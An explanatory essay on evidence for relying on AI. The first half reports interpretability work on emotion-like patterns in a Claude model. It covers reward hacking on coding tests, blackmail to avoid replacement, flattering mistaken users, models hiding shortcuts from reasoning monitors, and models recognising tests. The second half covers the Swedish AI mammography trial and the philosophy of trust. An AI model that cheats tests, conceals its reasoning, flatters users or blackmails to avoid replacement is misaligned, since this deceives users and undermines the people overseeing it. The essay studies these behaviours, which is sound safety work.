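A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Every token passes through a series of layers, and each layer turns it into a long list of numbers. An internal representation is a pattern in these numbers that stands for a concept, such as Paris or the past tense. If one pattern stood for desperation and another for lying, and they appeared even when the model's words were calm and plausible, people might learn something from them about an AI system that its words do not show.

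### Two hundred thousand short stories

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found patterns for emotions inside the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had some reason to expect such patterns. A model first learns to predict what comes next in a huge amount of human writing, and a desperate character in a novel makes different choices from a calm one, so keeping track of emotions should improve the predictions.

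Anthropic then trains the model to play a character, a helpful assistant called Claude. No company can specify how this character should behave in every situation. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people, including how they react emotionally.

The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics in which a character feels that emotion. This makes 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 altogether. They then recorded the model's activity as it processed the stories, ignoring the first 49 tokens of each because the emotion might not be clear yet. The pattern for desperation was

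average activity in the "desperate" stories − average activity across all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short and having characters. The researchers also removed patterns that were prominent in unemotional text.

A pattern found in this way might respond only to emotional words. To check, the researchers gave the model messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user who had been unemployed for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice. The patterns generally matched the implied emotions. In another test, a user mentioned taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, and the researchers changed only the size of the dose. As it rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" pattern became more active and the "calm" pattern less active, so the model seems to have been responding to the danger.

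### Turning an emotion up or down

The patterns also correlated with the model's choices. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" pattern more strongly (a correlation of 0.71) and the "hostile" pattern less strongly (−0.74).

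These correlations do not show that the patterns affected the choices. The researchers tested that by steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's activity while it works, or subtracting it:

new activity = old activity + strength × pattern

A strength of 0.05 means a change about one-twentieth the size of the model's typical activations. When the researchers added the "blissful" pattern while the model was reading about an activity, the model preferred that activity more. Adding the "hostile" pattern had the opposite effect.

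Psychologists can't do this with people. If they suspect that fear makes witnesses blink, they can't raise one witness's fear by 5%, leave everything else the same, and repeat the interview.

### A task with no honest solution

In one test, the researchers asked the model to write a program that adds up a list of 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second. The standard function in the programming language Python gave the right answer but took about five times too long. The model could either admit this or cheat.

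The lists in the tests happened to be evenly spaced, like 3, 6, 9, 12. The total of such a list can be found without adding up the numbers one by one:

total = (how many numbers there are) ÷ 2 × (first number + last number)

In one run, the model wrote a program that checked whether the first ten numbers were evenly spaced and, if so, applied this formula to the whole list. The program passed the tests, but it couldn't be relied on for correct totals. Given the numbers from 0 to 99,999 with 999 in place of 10, it would return a total 989 too low, without any warning. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

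Sofroniew and colleagues tracked the "desperate" pattern through a run in which the model cheated without any steering. Its activity was low at first, rose as the tests kept failing, and was high while the model considered the shortcut. It fell when the shortcut passed the tests, rose a little while the model checked the result, then fell again.

They then used steering on this task and six others that had no honest solution. Without steering, the model cheated on the list task 30% of the time. The table shows how often it cheated when they subtracted or added a pattern, at a strength of 0.05 for the list task and up to 0.1 for all seven tasks combined.

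| Tasks and pattern | Cheating with the pattern subtracted | Cheating with the pattern added |
|---|---|---|
| List task, "desperate" | 0% | 100% |
| List task, "calm" | 100% | 0% |
| All seven tasks, "desperate" | about 5% | about 70% |
| All seven tasks, "calm" | about 65% | about 10% |

Subtracting calm produced visible signs of emotion in the model's text, including capitals, self-interruptions and questions about whether it was supposed to cheat. Adding desperation led to about as much cheating, but sometimes with no visible sign of emotion. Anthropic describes the model's reasoning in these cases as "composed and methodical".

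Someone who judged the model by its calm tone would have had no warning that it was in a state that made cheating more likely. The internal measurement revealed that state. The cheating itself was easier to find, because the model discussed the formula in its reasoning and anyone could read the program.

### Functional emotions and felt ones

Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions because they affect behaviour roughly as a person's emotions do. They stress that this does not imply the model feels anything. A novelist can keep track of a character's despair, and use it to decide what the character does next, without feeling any despair.

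The patterns follow whichever emotion matters to the text at hand and do not seem to record a lasting mood. When the model reads emails from a desperate executive, the "desperate" pattern becomes active in response to the executive's state, and when it writes a story about a widow, the patterns follow the widow's emotions. In leakage, by contrast, the feeling belongs to the person who shows it.

Whether the model feels desperate matters a great deal for how people should treat it, but much less for deciding whether to use its code, because the cheating rate goes up either way.

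### Is desperation a good alarm?

Anthropic suggests monitoring these patterns while a model works, so that a spike in the desperation pattern prompts a closer look at the model's output. Steering shows that this pattern can cause cheating, but it is a useful alarm only if high readings are considerably more common when the model cheats than when it works honestly.

The "desperate" pattern is active in many situations that involve no cheating, such as when a user faces eviction or when the model notices that it is running out of room to finish a long coding session. A monitor that treated every spike as a sign of dishonesty would repeat Othello's error by drawing the wrong conclusion from an accurate reading. A spike is more useful as a reason to check the work again, because a false alarm then leads only to an extra check.

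Other emotions had effects that a watchful person might not expect. In a separate test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at an invented company. It learned that the company was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Adding desperation at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and adding calm reduced it to zero. (The version that Anthropic released rarely does this.)

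Subtracting the "nervous" pattern also led to more blackmail. The model usually showed some concern about the ethics of blackmail even when it went ahead, but with the pattern subtracted it seemed confident and expressed few moral reservations. A lack of nervousness was therefore the worse sign in this test, although airport officers treated nervousness as a warning.

Calm is not always reassuring either, because adding the "calm", "happy" or "loving" pattern made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong. One user believed their paintings predicted the future and was afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the idea. With the "loving" pattern added, it told the user they might be painting with "extraordinary intuition". Subtracting the pattern made the model blunter.

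This fits the finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training models to be warm made them agree more with false beliefs, and it suggests one way that could happen. The same reading can also be reassuring about one fault and worrying about another, because a high level of calm makes cheating on a programming task less likely but flattery more likely.

### Training a detector

Desperation is at most an indirect sign of dishonesty, so researchers also try to detect dishonesty itself. They collect answers they know to be honest or dishonest, record the model's activity during each, and have a program find the pattern in that activity that best separates the two groups. Then they test the pattern on new examples. The program will use any difference it finds, even one unrelated to honesty. If the dishonest answers were all longer, for instance, it might learn to detect long answers.

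Sofroniew and colleagues had this kind of problem with a detector for hidden emotions. They generated conversations in which a speaker had one of 15 emotions and either expressed it, hid it, or talked about something else. On new conversations of the same types, the detector named the hidden emotion correctly 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. It was right only 39% of the time when the speaker was discussing a neutral topic and the emotion never came up.

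The detector recognised three-quarters of hidden emotions, but the researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the conversations they had generated. When they tried it on a large collection of ordinary documents, it responded weakly, and the passages it responded to most had little to do with emotion. In the earlier test, it had also done slightly better on hidden emotions than on openly expressed ones (71%), which is hard to explain if it was detecting emotion.

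A dishonesty detector can fail in the same way. If it is trained on lies that researchers instructed a model to tell, it may respond to the instruction and miss lies that the model tells for other reasons. A good score on familiar kinds of lie is therefore weak evidence that the detector will catch the kinds nobody anticipated, which are the ones developers most need it to catch.

Even a detector that works on every kind of lie will raise many false alarms if lies are rare, as the polygraph does when it screens loyal employees. Take an invented detector that catches 90% of dishonest answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 10 out of 10,000 answers are dishonest, it flags 9 of them, along with about 100 honest answers:

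P(dishonest | flagged) = 9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

More than nine in ten of the flagged answers are honest. The detector would still be worth having, because a flag raises the probability that an answer is dishonest from 0.1% to 8%, and checking 109 answers takes far less time than checking 10,000. Checking an honest answer again causes only a short delay, whereas an employee who unfairly fails a polygraph may lose a job.

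Companies have begun to use such tools. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the commentator thezvi, lists "introspection probes" among the safeguards for Google's model of that name. These probes presumably measure internal activity. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. The translation could be wrong, but it could also reveal something that nobody had built a detector for.

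Jack Lindsey, who worked on the emotion study, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that tools for translating internal activity into text are becoming the basis of Anthropic's monitors for models in use, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic also examines internal activity after something has gone wrong, to learn what led its models to attack real computer systems and try to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

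### Reading the model's notes

A second source of evidence, which is easier to read, is the reasoning that reasoning models write out, called a chain of thought. *CoT Monitoring* describes a 2025 test in which OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o look for cheating by a more advanced model during that model's training. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it could see only its actions and final output. In its reasoning, the more advanced model often set out quite openly how it planned to get round the task.

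A model might write down a plan to cheat because its chain of thought is more like rough working in an exam than a message to someone else. A model that needs to write out the steps of a hard problem can't easily leave out the ones that matter. Written reasoning may therefore stay informative for the same reason as an honest signal, because deception carries a penalty. Thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is readable by default, and that the model can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive to, but then does worse on hard tasks.

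As models improve, they may depend less on writing out their reasoning. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without doing so. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey cites this trend as a reason to develop tools that measure internal activity directly.

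### A penalty in the wrong place

Developers can also make written reasoning less reliable as evidence by training on it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses an example that Google gave when it released the model in October 2026. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model was penalized for mentioning a shortcut as well as for taking one.

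The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The training run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. During training, the features of the model's solutions that go with cheating became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. But it used words related to cheating 61% less often, so anyone who judged it by its reasoning would have thought it was becoming more honest.

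To see how this affects someone who relies on the reasoning, imagine that the model attempts 1,000 tasks and at first cheats on 100 of them. It says nothing about the shortcut in 11 of the 100, so of the 911 solutions with innocent-looking reasoning, about 1% involve cheating. If cheating then rises by 26%, the model cheats on 126 tasks and keeps quiet about 46 of them. Assuming that the reasoning behind honest solutions always looks innocent,

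P(cheating | innocent-looking reasoning) = 46 / (46 + 874) = 5%

Innocent-looking reasoning is now about four times as likely to accompany a shortcut. It is still some evidence that the model took no shortcut, because the model mentions most of the shortcuts it takes (80 out of 126). These figures are approximate, since those features of the solutions are only a rough measure of cheating.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the misplaced penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in other models.

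A model penalized for mentioning shortcuts can avoid the penalty by taking fewer of them or by mentioning fewer of those it takes, and training rewards both equally. Like the warm smile in the first section, innocent-looking reasoning becomes weaker evidence once training rewards a model for producing it. Google avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason, according to a passage of its report quoted by thezvi.

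Anthropic similarly warns that a model trained to stop expressing emotions might keep the underlying representations and learn to mask them. Training a model to keep its "desperate" reading low would carry the same risk. A low reading afterwards might mean that the model no longer reacted to failure with desperation, or only that the measurement no longer detected the state.

### Training a model to admit it

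Training on a sign does not always make it less informative. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge when a hint had influenced its answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, when A was wrong. They then trained the model further, rewarding it for cheating by following other hints to wrong answers.

After the training that rewarded cheating, 88% of the model's responses were undisclosed shortcuts if it had not first been taught to admit the influence of hints, compared with 6% if it had. The figure was 99% when the model had instead been trained to resist the hints. The lessons in admitting influence worked by making the model more open. It acknowledged the influence of hints 8% of the time at first, 42% after the lessons, and 94% after the training that rewarded cheating.

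Google accidentally penalized its model for mentioning a shortcut, whereas Turpin and colleagues taught a model to mention one before it had any reason to cheat. Their result is encouraging because the later training used different hints. But these were all hints about the answer, and a model that admits to following a professor's opinion may not admit to rigging a test. Like the nervous robot's programmed blinking, a trained admission is good evidence when it appears, but its absence is reassuring only for the kinds of cheating that the training covers.

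### Compared with a blush

Anyone in the room can see a blush, but researchers need access to a model's inner workings to see its internal activity. With that access, they can measure the activity exactly, which an onlooker can't do with a blush. Anyone can get this access for models whose makers publish them in full. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have released free software for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its work, with a public demonstration on one such model. Anthropic does not publish Claude's inner workings, so its customers can't check whether the "desperate" pattern is active while Claude writes their code. They have to rely on what the company, or an inspector it lets in, tells them.

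A developer can change a model's internal activity directly by steering it, or gradually by training it, whereas few people can control a blush. In Sonnet 4.5, the training that turned the model into an assistant made the "gloomy" and "reflective" patterns more active and the "enthusiastic" pattern less active. Anthropic was not trying to fool anyone, but every developer would like its model to look safe. Before outsiders treat a measurement of internal activity as evidence, they therefore need to know whether the company trained the model on it.

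Such measurements might survive this kind of pressure if the sign and the behaviour share a cause, as in Koliofotis's red-beard explanation. The steering experiments found a partial link like this, because the "desperate" pattern that researchers measure is also one of the causes of the cheating. Training that really removed the pattern should therefore reduce the cheating but would not eliminate it, since the model still cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted desperation at a strength of 0.1.

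## An AI that reads mammograms: relying on a record instead of a face

In a large Swedish trial, software helped to read mammograms. It has no face or voice, never expresses concern, and had no contact with the women whose X-rays it examined. Researchers counted the cancers that screening found with its help and those that came to light later, and these counts can give people a reason to rely on the software without emotional cues.

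### Replacing the second radiologist

Clinics in Sweden invite women for a mammogram every 18 months to two years, or every year if their risk is high, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could make most second readings unnecessary.

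Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the standard group had 52,872. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains how the software sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate risk, and two read those with a high risk. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

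About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group needed only one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The total reading workload fell by 44%. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines these results with the trial's earlier ones on detection.

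| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between two screenings, or within two years of the last one. If the software had led radiologists to overlook tumours, more of these cancers should have appeared in the AI group. The researchers decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening only if they could rule out an increase of 20%.

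There were about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could plausibly range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AI-supported screening therefore passed narrowly. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = .41).

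The increase in cancers found at screening is much more certain. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives a ratio of 1.29 with a confidence interval from 1.09 to 1.51. But finding more cancers is not always good for patients. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding one, which doctors call overdiagnosis, can lead to needless treatment.

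Sensitivity can't reveal this problem, because of how researchers calculate it:

sensitivity = found at screening / (found at screening + interval cancers)

For the AI group this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. The figure rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including harmless ones. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The next screening might have caught many of the extra cancers anyway, and some may have been harmless.

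In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel takes it as a sign of real benefit that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That interpretation is reasonable, but Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer, so nobody yet knows whether AI-supported screening saves more lives.

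### Who can rely on the result

A woman who gets an all-clear wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. In the AI group, about 8 in every 1,000 women had a cancer that came to light at screening or before the next one was due. In an early analysis, clinics called back about 22 women in every 1,000 for further tests, which leaves 978 with an all-clear:

P(interval cancer | all-clear) ≈ 1.55 / 978 ≈ 0.16%

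An all-clear from AI-supported screening reduces the probability of cancer from about 0.8% to 0.16%, compared with about 0.18% after an all-clear from two radiologists without AI. A woman in a similar programme therefore has about as good a reason to accept an all-clear from AI-supported screening as from two radiologists, and that reason doesn't depend on the radiologists' bedside manner.

The trial also gives the managers of such a programme good reason to adopt the system, especially where radiologists are scarce. It doesn't justify doing without radiologists, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found about 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 93% to 104%). The review advises against averaging the results of such trials,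 because they were designed to answer different questions.

Managers in other countries also need to know whether the results would hold there. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings after AI was added, and false alarms fell. A German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain. Still, the similar results from three countries with different clinics are encouraging.

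The trial shows that the software and radiologist work well together on average, but that doesn't mean the radiologist should agree with the software on every mammogram. In smaller studies that Sánchez reviews, radiologists became much less accurate when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Even doctors trained in the limits of AI followed its bad advice.

Doctors may also lose skills they no longer practise. In one colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. Something other than the use of AI may have caused the drop. MASAI's results already include any mistakes radiologists made by following the software, but they do not show how well radiologists would read mammograms without it after using it for ten years.

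### Is this trust?

A woman who accepts an all-clear from the software could die if it missed a cancer. Whether she trusts the software or only relies on it depends on what trust requires.

Viehoff (2023) explains in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* that most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what the addition is. Annette Baier says it is an expectation of goodwill, and Karen Jones at first described trust as optimism about another person's goodwill. On these views, nobody can trust the mammogram software.

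Even trust between people may not require goodwill. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen cites Onora O'Neill's objection that patients can trust a doctor just for being professional. For example, a surgeon who dislikes a patient may still operate with great care.

Jones later argued that trustworthy people treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to do what that person needs. The philosopher Pepijn Al (2023) applies this idea to machines in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, arguing that trust helps people overcome the vulnerability of depending on others. Trusting a friend with a secret gives the friend a reason to keep it. But relying on a car does not prevent a breakdown, and the mammogram software would give a woman the same risk score whether she had complete faith in it or had never heard of it.

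In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a summary for general readers, Al accepts that a hospital that gave perfect care would not be trustworthy if its staff were indifferent to their patients' trust. Most patients would choose that hospital anyway. Responsiveness to trust may be part of what "trustworthy" means, but depending on something that lacks it can still be a good decision.

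Al's argument covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited task. A chatbot is harder to classify because its answer may well change if a user writes "I'm counting on you". Such a change would show that the chatbot responded to the user's words, but not that it treated the user's trust as a reason to be careful.

Another view is that trust is an emotional attitude, a settled way of seeing another person that depends only partly on deliberation. This would explain why people rarely calculate before trusting a friend, and why a broken promise can hurt so much. But the emotion belongs to the person who trusts, so this view does not imply that the trusted party has to display one.

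Some philosophers would aim for reliable machines rather than trustworthy ones. In their view, people need trust when they don't know how well someone will do a particular job. Parents may leave a baby with a neighbour who has never looked after one, because the neighbour is kind and careful and will probably manage. Such guesswork is much less necessary when researchers have tested software against known diagnoses. A conscience would not help the software find tumours, just as kindness would not help a radiologist with poor eyesight see them.

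This is persuasive for mammograms, but even the best record leaves some uncertainty because the next patient always differs somewhat from those in the trial. The uncertainty is much greater for a system that does many kinds of work.

### Trusting a rope

Philosophers who think people can trust machines usually start from a different idea of trust. Nguyen describes climbers who practise falling until it bores them. At first they rely on the rope but worry about it, and eventually they stop thinking about it. Nguyen considers this one kind of trust, in which people rely on something without continuing to question whether it will fail, and defines distrust as continuing to question it. People can trust the ground in this sense, and can feel betrayed by their own memory when it fails.

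Nguyen argues that people have limited attention and can't question everything they depend on, not that a rope can be morally at fault or that this is the only kind of trust. The account describes what happens when a radiologist stops worrying about the software, but it doesn't show that the radiologist is being reasonable. AI-supported screening still missed about one in five of the cancers that came to light. A woman at home can't check her own mammogram, so she loses little by putting the matter out of her mind, but the radiologist can check it and should.

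Philip Nickel's account, which Viehoff describes, fits the trial better. According to Nickel, people trust a system when they let it exercise discretion over something valuable and expect it to serve its purpose as it should. If it fails, they blame its designers. In the trial, clinics gave the software this kind of discretion by letting it determine whether a second radiologist would look at a mammogram.

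*Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI* (Carter, 2023) considers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp's account, which bases trustworthiness on a system's function. Carter finds that the account works well for AI that diagnoses cancer, but doubts that it extends easily to other kinds of AI. Software for reading mammograms has a fairly clear function, while the function of a chatbot is much less clear when one person uses it to write poems and another uses it to check a contract.

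Safdari (2024), in *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations*, gives emotion a larger role, proposing that people first come to see a machine as something like another mind through empathy, and that trust then grows as they deal with it over time. This may describe well how Replika users became attached to their companions, but it does not fit the women in the Swedish trial. They had no dealings with the software and nothing to empathise with, but they had much better evidence than Replika users did that the software would do its job.

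### What turns on the word

A woman deciding whether to accept an all-clear can ignore this dispute, since the probability that she has cancer is the same whether her attitude to the software is called trust or reliance. The choice of word matters more when something goes wrong. Critics worry that people who talk about trusting AI will blame the software for its failures and forget the company that made it. Al recommends that people rely on AI but trust its developers and users, and hold them responsible, because they can respond.

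Viehoff thinks the critics exaggerate the danger. In one study, people who thought AI could be trustworthy were no more likely than others to consider it fully morally responsible. Viehoff also points out a drawback of the critics' view. It implies that people can't distrust machines either, so an angry customer can only stop relying on them. When large companies make technology that people can hardly avoid using, public distrust may pressure the companies to improve it.

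Viehoff concludes that neither side has a decisive argument, and that people could manage well with either meaning of trust as long as they knew which one they were using. Problems arise when people mix the two, for example by calling software trustworthy because it is accurate and then assuming that it cares.

Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, propose that trustworthiness belongs to the whole network of people, rules and information around an AI system. The MASAI trial supports this proposal in one respect, because its record comes from software used together with Swedish radiologists, their equipment and their rules for calling women back. A clinic that bought only the software would get only part of what the trial tested.

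### A threshold for relying

Whatever people call it, they need to know how reliable a system has to be before they depend on it. The rule is the same as for the traveller who needed a stranger's help. Suppose that a success gains 10 units and a failure costs 90. If the system succeeds with probability *p*, the average result of relying on it is

10*p* − 90(1 − *p*)

This is positive only when *p* exceeds 90%. At 95%, relying on the system gains 5 units on average, and at 85% it loses 5.

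A system can pass this threshold and still be the wrong choice. If a doctor who succeeds 97% of the time is available, consulting the doctor gains 7 units on average, so an AI with 95% reliability is a poor substitute unless it is cheaper or quicker. When no doctor is available, the same AI is well worth using. MASAI is especially useful because it compared AI-supported screening with the screening women would otherwise have had.

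The probability also has to describe the right kind of success. Since only about 8 women in 1,000 had cancer, a program that declared every mammogram clear would be right about 99.2% of the time. It would pass a 90% threshold without ever finding a tumour. This is why the researchers reported sensitivity and specificity separately, and why a single accuracy figure is little help in judging software that looks for something rare.

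### What 300 successes prove

People usually have to estimate reliability from a limited number of trials. Suppose that a system has succeeded 300 times out of 300. It may seem perfect, but a system with a small failure rate *f* could have the same record by luck. The probability of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰, and this falls to 5% when

(1 − *f*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, or *f* ≈ 1%

A failure rate of about 1% is therefore still compatible with the record by the usual statistical standard. Roughly, a clean record of *n* trials rules out failure rates above 3/*n*.

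Higher stakes require a longer record. If a success gains 10 units and a failure loses 90, the failure rate must be below 10% for reliance to be worthwhile, and about 30 successes in a row would be enough to show that. If the loss is 9,990 units instead, the rate must be below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 successes in a row to show. If a failure would kill thousands of people, no company could run enough trials to show from successes alone that the rate is low enough.

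These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble future uses. Three hundred mammograms from one clinic may all come from the same X-ray machine, and the software could fail on the first one from a different machine. Sánchez describes a program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the program rated the one with sepsis as higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

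A record can also go out of date. Nguyen observes that climbers deciding whether to use an old rope need to know what has happened to that rope, and that knowing the manufacturer had good intentions isn't enough. Similarly, a clinic that installs a new version of the software should check that it performs at least as well as the old one on mammograms with known outcomes.

### From one task to many

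The software in the Swedish trial did the same job on every mammogram. A general-purpose chatbot may get a question about a rash, then one about a lease, then a request to repair a program. Its average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose a chatbot succeeds at 95% of 1,000 tasks, of which 900 are easy and 100 are hard. If it succeeds at 99% of the easy tasks, or 891, then it succeeds at only 59 of the hard ones. A user with a hard task would see a 95% success rate but face a 41% chance of failure.

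Even a good record on the right task may not carry over to people who use the system. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so its own score was a poor guide to how well doctors would do with it.

Another problem with general-purpose models is that they may behave differently when they are being tested. A model can recognise an unlabelled test from clues such as an invented company or an oddly convenient chance to misbehave. Volkswagen similarly sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test ended.

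Suppose a model recognises 270 of 300 tests as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 show how it behaves when it does not detect a test, and passing all 30 is compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. If the model recognised every test, 300 successes would not show how it behaves outside tests. Researchers can make tests more realistic, monitor a sample of the model's ordinary work, or look for signs of recognition in its internal activity, but each method can miss something.

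When people give someone an unfamiliar task, they often rely on that person's character, as the parents did with their neighbour. An honest accountant will probably be honest about an unusual transaction too. If researchers could show that a model had stable dispositions, users would have some reason to rely on it for tasks that nobody had tested. Such evidence would therefore be most useful for general-purpose AI, but it is also hardest to get for those systems.

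A record can still justify relying on a chatbot for one task at a time. A hospital that wants a chatbot to summarise patients' notes could have doctors check its summaries of several thousand old notes, then use only the tested version, and only for that job. The results would not justify letting the same chatbot choose drug doses, even though it might do so just as fluently.

### Tests, audits and lawsuits

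Few users can run thousands of tests, so they depend on others to run them. Developers test their own models before release and sometimes act on bad results. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within what it was authorised to do.

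This is better evidence than a promise to be careful, because a company loses money by holding back a product. If no model ever failed a company's tests, outsiders would have no way to know whether the models were good or the tests were easy. But a strict test can still miss some faults. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models have a serious fault, and that the tests stop 8 of those and none of the others:

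P(serious fault | passed) = 2 / (2 + 90) ≈ 2%

A user would have good reason to prefer a model that had passed, but 2% may still be too high if the model is going to run a power station.

Users also have to take the developer's word for what the tests found. Independent auditors can reduce this problem by checking whether the company ran the tests it described, whether it reported the failures, and whether it trained the model on questions it later used to test it. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The requirement starts in 2028.

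The value of an audit depends on what the auditor can examine. An auditor who sees only documents can confirm that a company followed its own procedures, even if those procedures overlook a serious fault. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace one who is too critical. Since developers may release several models in a year, an annual audit report can be out of date by the time a customer reads it.

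Liability gives companies a reason to look for faults themselves. Suppose a company could spend $2 million on tests that would prevent a 1% chance of $500 million in harm. The expected harm is $5 million, so a company that has to pay for all of it saves money by testing. If the victims can recover only a fifth of their losses, the company's expected bill is $1 million, and skipping the tests is cheaper. The threat of a lawsuit also deters a company less if it would go bankrupt long before paying in full.

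When a tumour is missed, it can be difficult to decide who should pay. The software may have given the mammogram a low risk score, the radiologist may have read it too quickly, or the clinic may have installed the software badly. Sánchez notes that responsibility for such decisions is spread across developers, the organisations that use their systems, and individual users. If the law makes clear in advance which of them must pay for each kind of failure, each has a reason to prevent the failures it would have to pay for.

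Audits and liability depend on somebody noticing the failures. Missed breast cancers are often discovered when the woman finds a lump and a doctor diagnoses it, and researchers can then go back to the original mammogram. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad pension advice may not discover the loss for 30 years, and may never connect it with the chatbot. A developer could have an excellent record on such questions because nobody had counted the mistakes.
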